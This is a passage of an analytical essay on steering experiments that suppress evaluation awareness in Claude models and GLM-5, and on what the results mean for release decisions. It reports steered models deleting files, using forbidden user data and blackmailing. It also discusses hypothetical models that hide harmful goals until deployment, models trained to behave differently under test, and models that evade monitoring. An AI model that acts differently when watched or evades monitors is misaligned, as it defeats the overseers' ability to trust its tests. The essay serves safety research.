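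2. They steered the model away from one direction at a time while it responded to the honeypots.
3. They counted misaligned actions and remarks about tests, leaving out responses that a classifier marked as garbled.
4. They did the same with ten random features, scaled to the same size as the chosen features.

| Model | Misaligned actions on the honeypots |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unedited | 0% |
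| Sonnet 4.5, steered away from a random feature | 0% for all ten |
| Sonnet 4.5, steered away from a chosen direction | From 0% up to 8–9% |
| Sonnet 4, its predecessor, unedited | About 11% |

All 14 chosen directions made the model mention tests much less often. Most produced misconduct on either none of the prompts or 1% to 5% of them.

The results differed between test sets. On 50 prompts that gave the model a chance to sabotage research, the unedited model mentioned a test every time and never misbehaved. Steering led to misconduct in one or a few of the 50. On a set about financial crimes, the unedited model mentioned a test only 10% of the time, and neither it nor the steered model misbehaved.

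### How strong the numbers are

Even on honeypots like these, the unedited model's true rate of misbehavior could be close to 3% despite a clean run on 100 prompts. A model that misbehaved on 3% of such prompts would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 of them without a lapse.

The rise to 8% is unlikely to be chance if we look at that one direction alone. Anthropic had the model always choose the most likely next token, so each prompt can serve as its own control. If the edit made no overall difference, a prompt that led to misconduct in only one condition would be equally likely to do so with or without the edit. The probability that all eight such prompts would show misconduct in the same condition is 2 × 0.5⁸, or about 0.008.

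But the 8–9% rate was the highest of 14 results. Multiplying the p-value of 0.008 by 14 gives 0.11, which is above the usual 5% threshold. That correction is probably too severe, because several of the directions raised the rate and they presumably overlap. However, the researchers also tuned the steering strength to make its effects as visible as possible, and the correction doesn't account for that.

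The random features are good evidence that the model doesn't start misbehaving whenever something disturbs its activations. But they are a size-matched control only for the ten chosen features, because the four directions from contrasting prompts had their own sizes. With only ten random features, a direction with no special effect would also have up to a 1 in 11 chance of producing more misconduct than all of them. Passing a 5% test by this comparison alone would require at least 19.

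Anthropic emphasises that even the steered model misbehaved no more often than Sonnet 4, but the steered model's true rate could easily be higher than Sonnet 4's. It misbehaved in 8 out of 100 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%. The comparison is also uneven, because only the new model had its recognition of tests suppressed. Sonnet 4 might have misbehaved in more than 11% of runs under the same treatment.

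### Why the edited model misbehaved

Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness. It adds that this needn't involve strategic deception, since recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. It takes the financial-crimes result as a sign that the model is fairly well aligned in any case.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on a version of Sonnet 4.5 from earlier in training. That version mentioned tests less often and sometimes misbehaved without any steering. Steering increased its misconduct more than the final version's, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic infers that training improved the model's conduct and that only part of the improvement depends on recognising tests.

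To check whether the chosen features matter in ordinary runs, the researchers took 1,000 unsteered responses from the earlier version and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the remaining responses, the activity of four of the features predicted which were misaligned slightly better than chance. This supports Anthropic's account, but the features explained only a small part of why the model behaved well on one attempt and badly on another.

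The steered model's misconduct has several possible explanations. In the compliance scan, the unedited model refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from the difference between "testing" and "conversation", it did its routine work and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Unspoken recognition of the test may have held the unedited model back. But Anthropic also suggests that the edit may have put the model into a mode where it takes every available action, or may have damaged its reasoning. A steering direction might also combine evaluation awareness with something about ethics, so that suppressing one suppresses the other. Anthropic thinks this unlikely because nothing in the prompts or the feature labels refers to good or bad conduct, but can't rule it out.

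These explanations matter because they imply different things about the model that people will use:

| Why the edited model misbehaved | What to expect of the unedited model in use |
|---|---|
| It no longer recognised the test | More misconduct than in the tests |
| It lost some of its ethical restraint | No particular reason to expect more |
| It could no longer reason properly | No particular reason to expect more |

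Some of the longer tests, in which another model acted as an auditor and built a scenario over many turns, are evidence that damaged reasoning is not the whole explanation. In one, Sonnet 4.5 had to improve a content filter and had access to user data marked as off limits. With the "Fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used the data while stating that this broke the rules. It had evidently kept track of the rules but no longer followed them. A loss of ethical restraint would explain this as well as a failure to recognise the test would.

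The same feature may also help the model act safely outside tests. A real email that asks an assistant to delete records may look suspicious too, and it is reasonable for a model that detects this to stop. If so, the steered model lacked a safeguard that the released model will have.

The 8% figure isn't an upper limit on misconduct in use, because the model may still have partly recognised the test. The figure could also be too high, if the edit removed useful caution along with the model's recognition of the test.

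Knowing what a direction represents isn't enough to predict what steering along it will do. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering towards a direction that detects a concept can suppress that concept. Steering away from a direction that detects evaluation awareness could therefore strengthen that awareness. The drop in remarks about tests makes this less likely for Sonnet 4.5, but a model can recognise a test without remarking on it.

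When steering uses a contrast between two concepts, its effect may also come from moving the model towards one or away from the other. The forum post *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* describes steering a model between expecting a human grader and expecting an automated one. The same page includes a follow-up analysis of whether the bad behaviour came from moving towards the automated grader or away from the human one. Steering away from "testing" and towards "conversation" may similarly change a model's behaviour because it now acts as if it were chatting, regardless of what it represents about tests.

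### Unrelated vectors in GLM-5

Outside researchers can't run these experiments on Claude because they don't have access to its activations. In 2026, a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, repeated the method on GLM-5, a model whose weights anyone can download. The team used a scenario in which the model has a chance to blackmail someone.

The team built its control vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing or ethics. In one pair, a woman puts a book on either the bottom shelf or the top shelf. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, Smith's AI-generated news summary of the team's post, reports that the vector from this pair changed the rate of blackmail about as much as one built from the contrast between evaluation and deployment. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering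 towards the top shelf led to no blackmail and frequent remarks about being in a test.

The details are second-hand, but if the finding holds up, it is a serious problem for the method. A researcher who tested only the evaluation vector would see blackmail rise and attribute it to the loss of evaluation awareness, even though a vector about bookshelves could have produced the same increase.

An awareness vector's effect should be compared with the whole spread of effects from unrelated vectors, because those can push in either direction and cancel out in an average. Suppose that five unrelated vectors change the rate of misconduct by −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 percentage points. Their average effect is zero, so a rise of 15 points under an awareness vector seems large, even though one of the five produced a larger rise. Measuring the spread takes many more than five controls.

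The team also found that the effect could reverse as the steering got stronger, so a developer can't assume that stronger steering gives a more cautious estimate. Smith reports that the team monitored GLM-5's performance in mathematics and in using software tools to check that the steering hadn't simply broken the model. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments are probably detecting real changes in behaviour under test, but recommends caution about safety claims that rest on them.

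The GLM-5 result shows that a developer has to try many kinds of control on its own model, because a control that is harmless in one model may not be in another. It doesn't show that the Sonnet 4.5 result was spurious, since the ten random features in that experiment produced no misconduct and were a different kind of control.

Steering may also get harder to use as models grow. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an informal post, reports that larger models had a narrower range of steering strengths that worked without spoiling the output. If this holds for the largest models, developers will find it harder to suppress evaluation awareness without damaging something else.

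### Later models and the decisions to release them

Anthropic kept running this experiment on new models. According to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing one awareness vector moderately increased misconduct in automated audits, while the other vectors and random controls had much smaller effects.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reported a similar experiment on an early version of that model. The researchers suppressed three vectors, one each for recognising a test, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. As controls they used pairs of unrelated sentences like the earlier bookshelf pair, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing each of the three awareness vectors moderately increased misconduct, while the controls had smaller or statistically insignificant effects.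 The largest increase was in helping people misuse the model. Deception increased only slightly, and no response scored above 4 out of 10 for it.

| Model | Misconduct with awareness suppressed | Compared with other models, unedited |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Up to 8–9% of honeypots | Below Sonnet 4 |
| Opus 4.6 | Moderate increase from one vector | Above Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, below Sonnet 4.5 |
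| Mythos Preview, early version | Moderate increase from all three vectors | Below Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |

Neither the Sonnet 4.5 card nor the Mythos Preview card presents the steering result as the reason for the release decision. Anthropic's explanation of the Sonnet 4.5 decision mainly concerns dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons, hacking and AI research, and doesn't mention the steering experiment. The experiment is part of a separate alignment assessment, which concludes that the model is very likely one of the most trustworthy released so far. Anthropic also says the white-box results are strong evidence that more realistic tests are needed.

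Anthropic didn't release Mythos Preview to the public, but gave a small number of partners access for cyber defence. It attributes this decision largely to the model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's companion *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) puts the risk of harmful autonomous action by the model at "very low, but higher than for previous models". That judgement draws on evidence including audits, monitoring during training, use inside the company and tests of how well the model can act covertly. The document also cites white-box work on recent models as further reassurance, but says the amount of this work is limited.

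### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a company gains 10 by releasing a model that is safe in use and loses 200 by releasing an unsafe one. The company should release the model only if the probability that it is unsafe is below 10/210, or 4.8%, by the threshold formula for acting under uncertainty. Before the experiment, the company puts this probability at 6%. Releasing the model has an expected value of 0.94 × 10 − 0.06 × 200 = −2.6, so the company shouldn't release it.

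The company now suppresses evaluation awareness, and the model behaves as well as before. How reassuring this is depends on how often models of each kind would pass. Say that 90% of safe models would pass, and that the other 10% would fail because the edit damages them. If half of unsafe models would pass too, then by Bayes' theorem

P(unsafe | pass) = (0.06 × 0.5) / (0.06 × 0.5 + 0.94 × 0.9) = 0.030/0.876 ≈ 3.4%

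and the company should release the model. If 80% of unsafe models would pass,

P(unsafe | pass) = (0.06 × 0.8) / (0.06 × 0.8 + 0.94 × 0.9) = 0.048/0.894 ≈ 5.4%

and it shouldn't. The break-even point is a pass rate of about 70% among unsafe models.

The company may have other options, such as a limited release to selected partners. Suppose a limited release would gain 2 if the model is safe and lose 20 if it isn't.

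| | Probability that the model is unsafe | Value of full release | Value of limited release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experiment | 6.0% | −2.6 | 0.7 |
| Pass, if 80% of unsafe models pass | 5.4% | −1.3 | 0.8 |
| Pass, if 50% of unsafe models pass | 3.4% | 2.8 | 1.2 |

Limited release beats keeping the model back in every row, but full release is better still if the experiment catches half of unsafe models.

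Sonnet 4.5's result was not a clean pass, but the company can't decide what to do from the size of the change alone, because the same change can make it more or less likely that a model is unsafe. Suppose steering raises a model's misconduct from 0% to 8%. If 30% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones would show such a rise, the probability that this model is unsafe goes up from 6% to 16%. But perhaps unsafe models tend to recognise tests in a way the steering vectors don't capture, while steering often damages the ethical reasoning of safe models. If 10% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones would show the rise, the probability falls from 6% to 3%.

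So the same 8% could be a reason to hold the model back or to release it. A p-value of 0.008 doesn't help the company choose, because it is only evidence that the edit changed this model's behaviour on prompts like these. The company needs to know how other models, safe and unsafe, would have responded to the same edit.

### Training models to behave differently under test

Researchers can get some evidence about this by building models whose hidden behaviour they already know. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints to its Python code when it recognises an evaluation, but not in deployment. Type hints label the kinds of data a program uses. The two-step training was meant to imitate how such a habit might arise naturally, and it included documents that described the model as having the habit.

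The researchers then used a steering vector to make the model act during evaluation as it would in deployment. They had built the vector from the model as it was before this training, so they hadn't fitted it to the behaviour they were trying to expose. That makes the success more informative, because a developer auditing a new model doesn't know what it might be hiding.

This provides a known right answer to check the method against, which the experiments on Claude lack. But type hints are harmless, and a model that stops writing them when steered may not have much in common with one that conceals a dangerous tendency. Safety training would give the second model reasons to behave well in a test beyond recognising that it is being tested.

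A company could repeat the exercise with models trained to do real harm only when they think they are in use. Statistically, it wouldn't need many. If 70% of unsafe models passed the steering test, three chosen at random would all fail it with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. Catching three out of three would therefore be enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the pass rate is below the break-even point. Catching six out of ten would also be enough.

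The "chosen at random" condition is hard to meet because the models would have to be a fair sample of the unsafe models that the company's own training might produce by accident, and nobody knows what those would be like. Anthropic has deliberately trained misaligned models, and reports that small changes to its normal training process didn't readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. It warns that it did this work with Sonnet 4 models and that Mythos Preview is much more capable, which limits how far the finding applies to the newer model.

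Results from other companies' models may not carry over either. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes experiments that steered several open models towards and away from test awareness. When awareness was suppressed, some models became safer while others complied more with harmful requests. A developer therefore can't use the size, or even the direction, of the effect in one model to correct another model's test scores.

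### Whether behavioural tests could be enough

The strongest reason for looking inside a model is that some unsafe models would pass any test of behaviour. Anthropic describes a hypothetical model that has harmful goals but decides it can't risk getting caught. It might do nothing wrong, or nothing that anyone notices, for months after release, so even good behaviour in use would not be sufficient evidence of alignment, let alone good behaviour in tests. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 or any of its earlier models was like this, because they weren't good enough at hiding things to avoid detection.

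Behavioural tests can't verify that a model is safe if an unsafe model that misbehaves only later would give the same answers on every test. Adding more tests wouldn't distinguish the two models, just as adding more patients to a study wouldn't distinguish two causal graphs that fit the same data. But a company deciding whether to release a model only needs to get the risk below its threshold.

Suppose the 6% consists of a 4% chance that the model is unsafe in a way that enough tests would reveal and a 2% chance that it is patiently unsafe. If perfect behavioural tests eliminate the 4% and never fail a safe model, the remaining risk is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.94), or about 2.1%. This is below 4.8%, so the company can release the model without looking inside it. If the two chances were instead 1% and 5%, the remaining risk would be 0.05/(0.05 + 0.94), or about 5.1%. No amount of behavioural testing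 would be enough, and the company would need another kind of evidence.

Evidence from internals could in principle distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one that behaves well until release, because two models that will act differently in use must differ somewhere inside. But it is hard to know what to look for. The unsafe model might represent its situation in a way that none of the 14 directions captures, and steering along them would then leave its good behaviour intact. A clean result would therefore do little to rule out such a model, which is the kind the experiment is meant to detect.

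Researchers can also use internals to measure how often a model recognises a test, without trying to change the model. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into short plain-language descriptions. After removing scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation, it found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in the audits. In most of these turns, the model hadn't mentioned a test. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous, and 83% showed no sign of awareness. Only seven of about 2,700 turns from real programming work inside the company showed signs of it.

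These figures suggest that the model treated most of the audits as real, which makes its behavior in them better evidence of how it behaves in use. Anthropic also saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the kinds of scenario where the model most often recognized a test without saying so and the other kinds. But that comparison is observational, and the scenarios differed in more than realism. The measurements are also rough, and a second method, which looked for a single direction, agreed only weakly with the first.

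Another way to address the problem is to make tests more realistic. Souly and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models would sabotage research, varying the purpose of the research, the kind of task, how much freedom the model had and whether it faced replacement. They found no confirmed sabotage, and none of the models could reliably distinguish the test transcripts from real deployment data.

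This is better evidence about use than a clean score on honeypots that a model recognises 80% of the time, and it doesn't depend on what a steering vector does to the rest of the network. But it doesn't remove the problem. Souly and colleagues list the range of scenarios and evaluation awareness among the limits of their work. A more capable model may learn to tell the test from real use. An unsafe model might also pass a perfectly realistic test if it misbehaves only when the stakes are much higher than anything in the test.

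The company can also reduce the damage that an unsafe model could do. Anthropic assesses separately how likely a model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. In the example with a loss of 200, suppose monitoring would halve the expected loss from an unsafe model to 100. The threshold then rises to 10/110, or 9.1%. At a risk of 6%, full release is worth 0.94 × 10 − 0.06 × 100 = 3.4, even without the steering experiment. But a model that behaves differently in tests may also behave differently when it detects that it is being monitored. The company has to test the monitoring against a model that is trying to evade it before counting on that reduction.
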